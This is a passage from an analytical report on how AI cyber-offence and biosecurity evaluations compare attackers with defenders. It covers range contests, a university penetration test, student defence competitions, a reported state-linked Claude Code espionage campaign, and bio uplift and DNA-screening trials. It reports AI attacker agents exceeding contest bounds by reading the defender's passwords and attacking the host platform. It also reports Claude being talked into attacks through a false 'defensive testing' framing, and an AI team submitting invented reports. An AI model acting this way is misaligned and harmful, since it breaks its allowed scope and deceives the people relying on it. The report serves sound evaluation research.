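CyberArena penalises the move that produced the zeros on MHBench. Separate programs run tests written for each task to check that each service still works, and a team loses points if it switches its service off or blocks all traffic. Availability makes up a third of the total score, and capturing the opponent's flags and protecting one's own make up the rest.

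This rule seems to change the kind of skill defence requires. On MHBench, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but defended as well as Opus 4.6. A defender can block all traffic without understanding the flaw. In CyberArena, by contrast, systems that attacked well also tended to defend well, with a correlation of 0.85. To stop an attack while customers keep using the service, a defender needs to know what the attacker is exploiting, which is much the same knowledge an attacker needs.

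*Cybersecurity AI*, a 2025 study of 15-minute contests, shows how strongly the definition of success affects the comparison between attack and defence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played both sides in all 23 matches. Each team ran one agent that attacked and another that defended, which gave 46 results for each role.

| Outcome | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
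| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Patched, kept services fully available and let nobody in | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers, by a factor of almost two, when installing a patch counted as a successful defense. This difference disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running. The study concludes that AI gave attackers no significant advantage either.

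That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the data are compatible with a large advantage for attackers. The attackers' rate of 28.3% is 13 points above the strictest defensive rate of 15.2%, with a rough 95% confidence interval from about 4 points in the defenders' favour to about 30 in the attackers'. The uncertainty is probably greater than this interval suggests, because the 46 results came from only 20 machines and both teams in a match faced the same machine.

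The comparison also becomes stricter only for defenders, who must now run a fully working service that nobody enters, rather than just patch a flaw. Attackers still only have to get in, which is the start of an attack. Few teams went on to capture a flag, and only one captured the flag that required full control of the machine. If success had required full control, attackers would have looked far worse than defenders. Neither role seems to have been easy for this model in 15 minutes.

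The study also doesn't show how many attacks the defenders prevented, because every machine in every match had a defender. The strictest measure counts a defence as complete even if the attacker never found a flaw to exploit. A team could also earn the credit for patching a flaw that its opponent wasn't using.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of security tests, reports that leading models scored about 70% on questions of security knowledge but only 20 to 40% on multi-step attack-and-defence tasks. This gap is weak evidence of how much an opponent lowers performance, because answering questions and breaking into a machine are different tasks. The paper also found that the match between a model and the software running it changed performance in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6. That is larger than the fall from 100% to 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol in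 CyberArena. Testers who changed the agent's software between the undefended and defended runs could easily mistake the effect of the software for the effect of the opponent.

### Which side the tests favoured

The range studies gave their defenders a 30-minute head start, a warning that an attack was coming and every administrator password. A company does have better access to its own network than an intruder has, but it rarely gets a warning before an attack.

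The attackers were also noisy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to move slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it still scanned the network and guessed passwords so aggressively that it set off thousands of alerts. They acknowledge that their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a stealthier attacker. The finding is also relevant to the AI Security Institute's results, because at least one capable model failed to stay quiet even when asked to. It is unclear whether newer models follow such an instruction better.

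Some of the defenders' failures, however, look avoidable. The researchers wrote the instructions for Opus 4.6 and gave them to alias2-mini unchanged, although smaller models often need more explicit guidance. A checklist that included the monitoring software's passwords might have changed the result on the company network. Like tests that give attackers a small token budget, these studies are therefore a poor guide to what a well-prepared AI could achieve in defence.

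The attackers sometimes went outside the intended contest. In an early session, both agents shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. When the defences held, attackers attacked the platform that hosted the exercise and the defender's own computer, until the researchers prohibited this. Such rules are necessary to keep a test running, but they also remove options that a real attacker would have, such as breaking into the company that hosts the victim's servers.

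Staff of Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company that sells defensive AI, led four of the five studies with results, all except CyberArena. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the range experiments to promote the company's product as "a military-grade asset". The company therefore has a reason to stress the zeros, and the "0 to 55%" headline leaves out the worst results. But the same researchers published the self-lockout, the misplaced firewall rules and the 11 lost machines, all failures of the company's own model, alias2-mini. The commercial interest is more reason to distrust the summary than the underlying figures, which are detailed enough for readers to draw their own conclusions.

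The models tested are also out of date. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the winner of CyberArena, failed every run on Zero Energy. Two Astra models have since beaten Zero Energy, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, but neither took part in the matches described here.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that stronger models need not make tests with defenders obsolete, because attacker and defender improve together. This is plausible when both sides are copies of the same model, and CyberArena's wide spread of results partly supports it. But the two sides may not gain equally. If a model becomes much better at finding unknown flaws, both copies have the same knowledge, but the defender has to find and fix every usable flaw while the attacker needs only one. The defender's advantage is that it can read the source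 code and reset the passwords. The matches so far involve too few generations of models to show which side's advantage is larger.

Results from older attacking models still apply to people who use cheaper models. The AI Security Institute found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. A criminal using that kind of model today may resemble the attacker in these experiments quite closely, but the victim is unlikely to have an AI defender that started work half an hour before the attack.

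## AI systems against human teams and real networks

Most organisations with defenders have human ones, who protect networks that are older and messier than a cyber range. There is little evidence from such settings, and it covers different roles. An AI system can attack or defend on its own, or help people do either, and success in one role is weak evidence about performance in the others.

### An AI attacker on a university network

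Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave ten security professionals and several AI agents the same task of finding and reporting weaknesses in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. Each professional received an ordinary student account, four days of access and $2,000, and worked for up to ten hours.

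The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. Its lead agent assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used only OpenAI's GPT-5. The other rotated its lead agent among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for the skill needed to discover and exploit it.

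| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| GPT-5 in CyAgent, a simpler agent | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version with several models came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on technical difficulty or the number of valid findings. The other version, which used GPT-5, came seventh of the 15 people and agents ranked, ahead of five professionals. Each version ran once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The winner also had an advantage from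 doing a lot of reconnaissance before the official start.

The university's defenders knew about the test and held back. The IT staff manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. One of them watched the network's logs throughout the agents' runs, but only to prevent damage, not to force anyone off the network. In the step model's terms, the study therefore measured p on a real network but not d, the detection chance.

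Everybody benefited from this leniency, so it distorts the ranking less than it distorts the absolute results. It could still have favoured the agents if they set off more alarms than the people did. A count of approved actions for each participant would help settle this, but the results do not include one. The other evidence on noise is mixed. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once. It also reported a successful login after the server had rejected its password, a mistake that had no consequences here but could lead to a locked account elsewhere. But in the one side-by-side comparison that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, ARTEMIS started with lighter scans than the professional did.

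The study is more informative about how easy it is to break into real networks. All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw, even though the university scanned for weaknesses every month and had strict rules on updates. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose encryption was so outdated that the professionals' browsers refused to load its page. The AI Security Institute's hardened range, Zero Energy, had no neglected machines like this. But ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found using one.

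The choice of agent software also mattered much more on the live network than on CTF tasks. On a standard set of those tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. ARTEMIS's planning and note-taking matter far more over ten hours in a large network than in a short exercise. The static test therefore understated what the model could do with better software, for a reason unrelated to defenders. Claude Code, which used one of the same models as ARTEMIS, refused the task and found nothing.

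### An AI defender among student teams

AI agents competed as defenders in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026. Ten student teams of eight, each the winner of a regional contest, defended copies of a simulated network against human attackers for two days. The Star reports that Anthropic entered an eleventh team made up entirely of AI agents, with up to 32 working at a time and little help from the company's staff. The agents finished seventh of 11.

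In this test, AI agents defended a network against veteran human attackers about as well as a mid-ranked team in a strong student competition. The test was harder than most matches between AI systems because these veterans brought custom malware and could change their plans as they went.

The ranking is imprecise because a team's place depended partly on which attackers it drew. Red-team member qweary (2026) writes in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that the organisers assigned two to four attackers to each team, and that attackers rarely attacked other teams. Four people attacked the student team that came sixth. The Star names two people who attacked the AI team, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, and both relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

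A team's rank also combines different abilities. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, qweary's account of a regional contest a month earlier, gives more detail about how an AI team earned its points. It reports that Anthropic's 30 to 40 agents came fifth of nine, although they kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. Teams also earn points for business tasks, such as writing reports, and qweary estimates that the agents submitted more of these than all the other teams combined. The judges rejected over half of the agents' submissions as nonsensical, invented or incomplete, and the agents had to skip some tasks that required physical equipment. A company that wanted to know whether AI could keep its payroll running would learn more from the uptime figures than from the team's overall rank.

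The regional contest also produced a failure that no fixed attack would have exposed. The AI team printed a message boasting of what it had detected. The attackers replied that it had identified the wrong server as theirs, and suggested that it look more closely at its own services and files. After an attacker took down the team's router, the agents began shutting down their own services, apparently treating them as compromised. They eventually recovered, but lost a lot of time. Qweary had also planted an obvious fake account, hoping that the agents would remove it and then treat the system as secure. If human defenders can mislead an AI attacker in the same way, static tests may overstate its success.

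Qweary competed in the contest and had written an AI attack tool for it, so these accounts are not neutral. But they include details that reflect badly on both sides.

Earlier results do not establish a trend, because the competing teams, the attackers and the models all changed between events. Anthropic reports that Claude came tenth of 28 in a qualifying round in February 2025, but adds that the attackers did not target it as aggressively as they targeted the human teams. In another round that year, a challenge opened with an animation of fish swimming. A person could stop it with one keystroke, but according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), Claude could not work out how to respond and lost track of its work.

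None of these contests compared the AI defenders with an absent or passive team, so the results cannot show how much the AI defenders reduced the damage. They also do not show how an AI attacker would fare against human defenders.

### People who attack with AI tools

The contests also provide some evidence of how AI can assist skilled attackers. At the national final, Dan Borges, a security engineer, used agents to plant malicious software on several dozen machines while he planned his next move. One of the agents installed the malware on Borges's laptop to study it. While Cowen was at lunch, one of his agents detected that a defending team had installed new software, looked up the default password, broke in and passed the password to other agents. Borges and Cowen both said the tools depend on the skill of the person directing them.

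The only numbers come from qweary, who used the AI tool at the regional contest and submitted more than 30 successful attacks for scoring on the first day, compared with five to ten in the whole of earlier events. That is a large difference, but the organisers had also nearly doubled the number of scored services since the season's earlier invitationals, and qweary had gained experience over the season. Four of the eight student volunteers on the red team used the tool, and qweary describes the difference between users and non-users as immense. If the organisers had assigned the tool at random and published each student's results, this would have been a small uplift trial against live opponents, which is rare.

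The student defenders also had access to AI, as Anthropic offered each team at the regional contest $100 of Claude usage. Any uplift measured there would be the advantage that AI gives an attacker when the defender has it too. This may be more useful for forecasting real harm than uplift against defenders without AI, although few organisations defend themselves as attentively as a team in a contest.

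Refusals limited the attackers to some extent. At the national final, several red-team members found that their AI tools refused to work on the simulated industrial equipment, and Anthropic temporarily flagged qweary's account for a possible breach of its terms. An attacker with an unrestricted model would not have had this problem, so in this respect the contest probably understated how much AI can help attackers.

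### What military exercises have measured

NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia has organised Locked Shields, the largest international live-fire cyber exercise, every year since 2010. The 2026 edition involved more than 4,000 defenders in 16 blue teams and over 8,000 attacks, according to AWS (2026), which supplied much of the computing. A result from AI agents running or attacking one of those teams would be among the best evidence available, but none has appeared.

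Researchers have wanted to enter a fully automated team since at least 2021, when a group including Roland Meier, of Switzerland's Cyber-Defence Campus, published a design for one. In *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*, Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025) still described such a team as a vision. They note that an annual exercise is a slow way to measure progress, and call for an environment in which researchers can repeat the same test many times without human attackers. They also warn that real attacks are subtler than those in an exercise.

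The paper's main contribution is a dataset from the 2024 rehearsal, with 20 million network connections recorded over 31.6 hours. It contains a useful measurement of a conventional detection program rather than a language model. The program, which is widely used, raised many false alarms while the red team was doing nothing.

AI agents took part in the March 2026 rehearsal, which had 16 blue teams and about 6,000 attacks. Pihelgas (2026), a member of the research team that tried them, lists tasks such agents can do, including sorting alerts and deciding which incidents most threaten a service. In one experiment, several machines had the same flaw, and the agent on each machine found it separately and at a different time. Sharing the first discovery could have protected the other machines sooner. Pihelgas gives no detection rates, scores or comparison with a team that lacked the agents.

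Suppliers have made bolder claims. Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) calls the 2026 exercise "an irreversible turning point" and presents the company's own AI as proven there. The company's earlier range experiments had faults, but it at least reported session times and counts of captured machines for them.

The UK's Defence Cyber Marvel exercise in February 2026 had more than 2,500 participants and gave AI assistants to all of its roughly 40 blue teams. In *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, Garside (2026) calls one of the assistants "transformative" because it combined hundreds of alerts into a few accounts of what the attackers were doing. Garside works for Elastic, which supplied that assistant. Because every team had the assistants, the exercise had no comparison group, and faster responses could equally have come from the training that Elastic offered beforehand.

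The same exercise shows how organisers can set the strength of the defence. Elastic switched its endpoint protection to a mode that raised alerts but blocked nothing, and turned off one kind of detection because it would have exposed most of the attackers' tools. The teams got full protection back only towards the end, after the attackers had established themselves. This suits training, because defenders learn little from an attack that software stops immediately. But using the attackers' success rate to estimate real risk would give too high a figure. *AEGIS* (2026) studies using AI to plan the routes that attackers take through an exercise network, which might eventually make it practical to run exercises more often.

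### Intrusions by criminals and states

Real victims can respond to an attack however they like. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity among its users, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, reports that the attackers got Claude to take part by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

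Some of the break-ins succeeded, but The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes them only as "a subset". *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack compromised several networks at once, using freely available tools and despite errors in Claude's reasoning. Without an exact count, the success rate is unclear. Three successes among 30 targets would be 10%, and ten would be 33%. Even an exact count would not explain why the other attempts failed. The targets' security teams might have stopped them, or Claude might have made mistakes that would have caused them to fail on an undefended network too.

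According to the public account, the AI company ended the campaign by banning the attackers' accounts. Cyber ranges include no opponent that can do this. A developer can cut attackers off only if it can monitor their use of the model, which it can't do when they run an openly available model on their own computers.

The attacks that AWS described, on more than 600 network security devices, followed in early 2026. In June, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over 12 months.

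On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that attackers were combining automated tools made for red teams with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission. The weaknesses that the attackers exploited were not new, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

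That is reassuring for any one organisation that follows the advice, but less reassuring as a forecast of what would happen if they all did. The attackers used old weaknesses because those still worked. If every organisation closed them, some attackers would give up, while others would spend more on each target or turn to better models. The NCSC itself published a much more urgent warning a week later, on 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The two are consistent if the November attacks mostly involved cheap models and the December warning concerns the newest ones. On Zero Energy, the newest models broke through defences that already followed much of the usual advice.

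### Which attacks investigators see

Evidence from real attacks has the realism that cyber ranges lack, but it is not a random sample. Investigators only learn about attacks that somebody noticed, so clumsy attackers are over-represented and successful spies may be missing altogether.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in a year, 900 of them crude and 100 skilled, and good practice would stop all of the crude ones and none of the skilled ones. Investigators hear about 60% of the crude attacks (540) and 10% of the skilled ones (10). They would correctly report that good practice would have stopped 98% of the attacks they saw. Across all 1,000 attacks the figure is 90%, so the share that good practice cannot stop is more than five times as large as it appears. The NCSC's finding is consistent with this scenario, but also with one in which hardly any skilled attacks occur.

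Leaving out failed attacks has the opposite effect. Firewalls and spam filters block many attempts automatically, and few companies report an attack that achieved nothing. If investigators see only the attacks that cause trouble, the recorded success rate will be too high. The net effect on any published rate depends on which omission is larger. This probably varies between criminals and spies, because criminals often reveal themselves by demanding money and spies don't.

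Attackers also choose their targets. If a bank with an excellent security team has recorded no AI-run break-ins, the team may have stopped 50 attempts, or nobody may have tried. The bank's logs might show which happened, but public reports rarely do. The attacker in the AWS case left well-defended networks alone, so the campaign produced much evidence about how AI performs against weak targets and almost none about strong ones. The lack of successful attacks on well-defended networks is therefore poor evidence that static tests overstate the danger to them.

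Finally, different investigators miss different things. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do but can't see attackers who use other companies' models. A victim's security team can see what happened on its network but often can't tell whether a person or an AI system was responsible. Reports of AI attacks can therefore rise because there are more attacks overall, because a larger share of them use AI, or because investigators have become better at recognizing when AI was used.

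Combining the two kinds of record would help estimate the total number of attacks. Suppose AI companies identify 50 attacks from their users' accounts, investigators identify 40 from victims' networks, and ten attacks appear on both lists. The investigators found ten of the companies' 50, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all attacks, the total is about 200, compared with 80 on the two lists combined. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous attacks are more likely to appear on both lists. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Using this method for AI-run attacks would require companies and victims to share details that both prefer to keep private.

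### The missing match

As of early December 2026, no published test has pitted the newest AI models against a professional security team that is free to respond. The ARTEMIS study used models from 2025, and the professionals in charge of the network did not interfere. The defenders in the student contests did respond, but they were students or AI agents, and people directed the attacks.

Researchers also do not know how visible an AI attacker is to ordinary monitoring. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of attacking agents, found that they left the kinds of traces that standard security software looks for. It leaves for future work which traces would raise a confident alarm and which would pass unnoticed. Dotterrer and colleagues judge that current agents fall short of the demands of real operations, but they based this on three months of weekly discussions among experts, not on tests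 of an agent against a defender.

Nobody can therefore say yet how far the perfect scores on Zero Energy would fall against a team of professional defenders. However, evidence from real networks suggests that many organisations are easier to break into than Zero Energy was. The lack of a defender in the test makes no difference for organisations that have nobody monitoring their networks.

Repeating the ARTEMIS study with a small change could reduce the uncertainty. Each time the IT staff let through a flagged action that they would normally have blocked, they would record it. The researchers could then calculate each participant's score up to the first such action as well as the full score. The shorter score would understate what a real attacker could achieve, since an attacker could try another route after being blocked, and the full score would overstate it. If the staff's records were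 accurate, the result against that team's usual blocking would probably lie between the two. Measuring how well the team could find an intruder that had set off no alarms would still require letting the team hunt for one.

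## Biosecurity uplift studies and the barriers they leave out

The university in the ARTEMIS study could let people break into its real network because its staff could step in before anyone did damage. No researcher can let volunteers make a real biological weapon, so biosecurity trials use a harmless task that needs similar knowledge or skill. This keeps the trials safe but leaves out everyone who would react to a real plot. A DNA supplier has no reason to refuse an order for a harmless experiment, and nobody reports such an experiment to the police.

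### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as students with little laboratory experience, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups can use ordinary resources such as search engines, and one can also use AI. If participants chose their own group, those who chose AI might already be more capable. Everyone then attempts the same stand-in task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI.

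Take the earlier example, in which 25 of 100 novices succeeded with AI and 10 of 100 without it. The standard error of that 15-point uplift, which measures how much the figure would vary by chance between repeated trials, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 5 to 25 points. With only 20 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from −8 to 38 points, so the researchers couldn't rule out that AI made people worse at the task.

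What an uplift result means depends on the comparison group. Anthropic compares its models with the internet, as the most easily accessible alternative. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares the company's open model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an open model already available. Its planning trial was small and found no statistically significant difference between the two. Even a large trial with that result would show only that Beam gives little uplift over Kimi K3, which might itself give a lot of uplift over a search engine.

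Uplift trials are slow, but the cheaper alternative, multiple-choice testing, is no longer informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approach perfect scores on most multiple-choice biology tests. Models can still improve on the harder Virology Capabilities Test, but Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it in September 2026, compared with an expert average of 0.22.

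### Planning trials since 2024

In most biosecurity trials, participants write a plan or a laboratory protocol, which experts then check for mistakes. The two most recent are Beam's trial, from November 2026, and Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants in Anthropic's exercise had 16 hours for one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The newer model apparently saves much more time without making the plans workable.

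In the same exercise, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. This is weaker evidence than results from a control group, because people who have just relied on a tool for two days cannot judge well how they would have done without it.

Anthropic's April 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview included a control group of six people who had only the internet. The participants, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult but already published virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group.

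The table shows the average number of critical failures. The last column gives an illustrative chance of avoiding all 18 possible failures, assuming they are equally likely and independent.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures | Implied chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
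| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1% |
| Anthropic's benchmark for concern | – | 1.8 | 15% |

A protocol with two critical failures still fails, and every protocol in the trial had at least two. But in the illustration, a modest-looking drop from 6.6 failures to 4.3 multiplies the implied chance of a flawless protocol by more than 25. A real plotter could also discover and correct mistakes in the laboratory, which these participants could not do.

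Anthropic's first trials of this type, in 2025, were similar in size. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial by any of the six other developers it examined. AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes Anthropic's account, reports that people with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code* adds that the remaining errors would still have stopped many would-be attackers.

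*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 15 groups of three planned attacks (Walsh, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than plans written with the internet alone, a difference well within chance (p = 0.64), according to AI CERTs, a training company. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, an online summary, notes the researchers' own warning that the method is sensitive to who is in each team. One strong biologist in a group of three could easily outweigh the effect of a chatbot.

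### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people carry out laboratory work, not only plan it. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

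Five tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to work out which supplies they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −9 to 6. Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the two success rates at 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the main result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

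The trial was imprecise because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial favour AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, against 55% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but the data probably still point to a modest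 benefit.

As the weeks passed, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. These findings are another reason to be cautious about the participants' estimates in the Mythos 5.2 exercise.

The small effect has two competing explanations. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and struggle to put into words. If so, better chatbots won't help much. The other is that the models gave bad advice, in which case better chatbots might help more.

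Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence for the second explanation in the participants' notebooks and chat records. They examined the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, a step that needs only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because their requests included the right pieces, but only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 who had a chance, rather than 21% of the 56. The 41% may somewhat overstate novices' practical skill, since people who chose correctly were perhaps more able in other ways too. But a large part of the failure happened before practical skill mattered, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several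 of the mistakes responsible.

AI has a much larger measured effect when people work only at a computer than when they work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Its 57 participants answered ready-made test questions, whereas those in the laboratory first had to work out what to ask. A screen-based trial is therefore a poor substitute for a laboratory one, even when no opponent is involved. Reflection AI is running laboratory trials that should show whether newer models have narrowed the gap.

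### Getting past the supplier

No participant in the laboratory trial was refused materials from the inventory. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. In a planning trial, no supplier reads the orders that a plan calls for. Suppliers refusing to provide materials is the earliest of the missing barriers, and the only one that researchers have tested by attacking it, repairing it and attacking it again.

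Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz point out in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that DNA synthesis is a natural place for a check because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. Suppliers use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether that software would recognise dangerous proteins after AI design tools had altered them. It missed thousands of the altered versions. The researchers then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to repair the software and retested it. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

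The rate before the repair is less certain. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary, states that the variants evaded 75–77% of screening systems. That is a share of systems, while the 97% is a share of sequences, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the earlier figure in fact refers to sequences, detection rose from about a quarter of them to 97%, though the later figure covers only the sequences judged most dangerous.

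Both the attack and the defence in this study existed only on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so some of the 3% that got through might have been harmless. The study also stopped after one repair. An adaptive attacker would have studied the repaired software and tried again, and would not have shown the suppliers what it had found.

Anthropic has used a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in which a model must design DNA that both passes screening software and works. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's designs could do one or the other but not reliably both, and it did worse than two older models. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. The company is dropping the test because the automatic grading may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would. Between the two reports, it had also changed its definition of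 "high concern" from evading every screening method for at least one pathogen to evading every method for all ten. The screening software in the test also never changes, so even a perfect score would only show that a model can evade an outdated version.

A supplier's response to a flagged order may matter as much as the software that flags it. Suppose an attacker can submit 20 different orders, each with an independent 3% chance of passing. If the supplier only cancels flagged orders, the attacker has a 46% chance of getting at least one through. If the supplier also bars the customer after the first flagged order and warns its competitors, the chance falls to 3%. The Science study measured how well the software flags orders, but nobody has published a comparable measurement of how staff respond to the flags.

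Screening also can't stop orders placed with companies that don't screen. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes gaps in the US rules on DNA screening. If 10% of suppliers did no screening, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would succeed about 13% of the time, and one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed every time.

### Colleagues, investigators and doctors

The next barrier is the risk of being noticed. In a real laboratory, a colleague might wonder why a student is working at night on something unrelated to his degree. In the trials, everyone nearby was a participant or staff member and knew the work was legitimate. Nobody seems to have measured how often colleagues report such suspicions, or how often they are right.

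AI companies can now observe people who use their models for such work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder notes that the company blocked them voluntarily, with no legal duty to do so. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many cases the company missed. The company also cannot observe anyone who runs an open model instead.

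There is even less evidence on the next barrier, investigation by police or intelligence agencies. Agencies seldom disclose the plots they stop, and nobody can count the people who gave up for fear of being caught. The value of investigation also depends on the plotter. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis of nine layers of defence. The analysis concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, while states mostly have to be deterred. Trials with novices therefore concern the attackers that these barriers are best able to stop.

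The last barrier is the public health response. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, health officials offered antibiotics to thousands of others who might have been exposed. It is uncertain how many lives this saved, and a contagious disease would test the response very differently. But a trial that ends when a participant produces a sample cannot measure the effect of this barrier.

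### How much interference Aum Shinrikyo met

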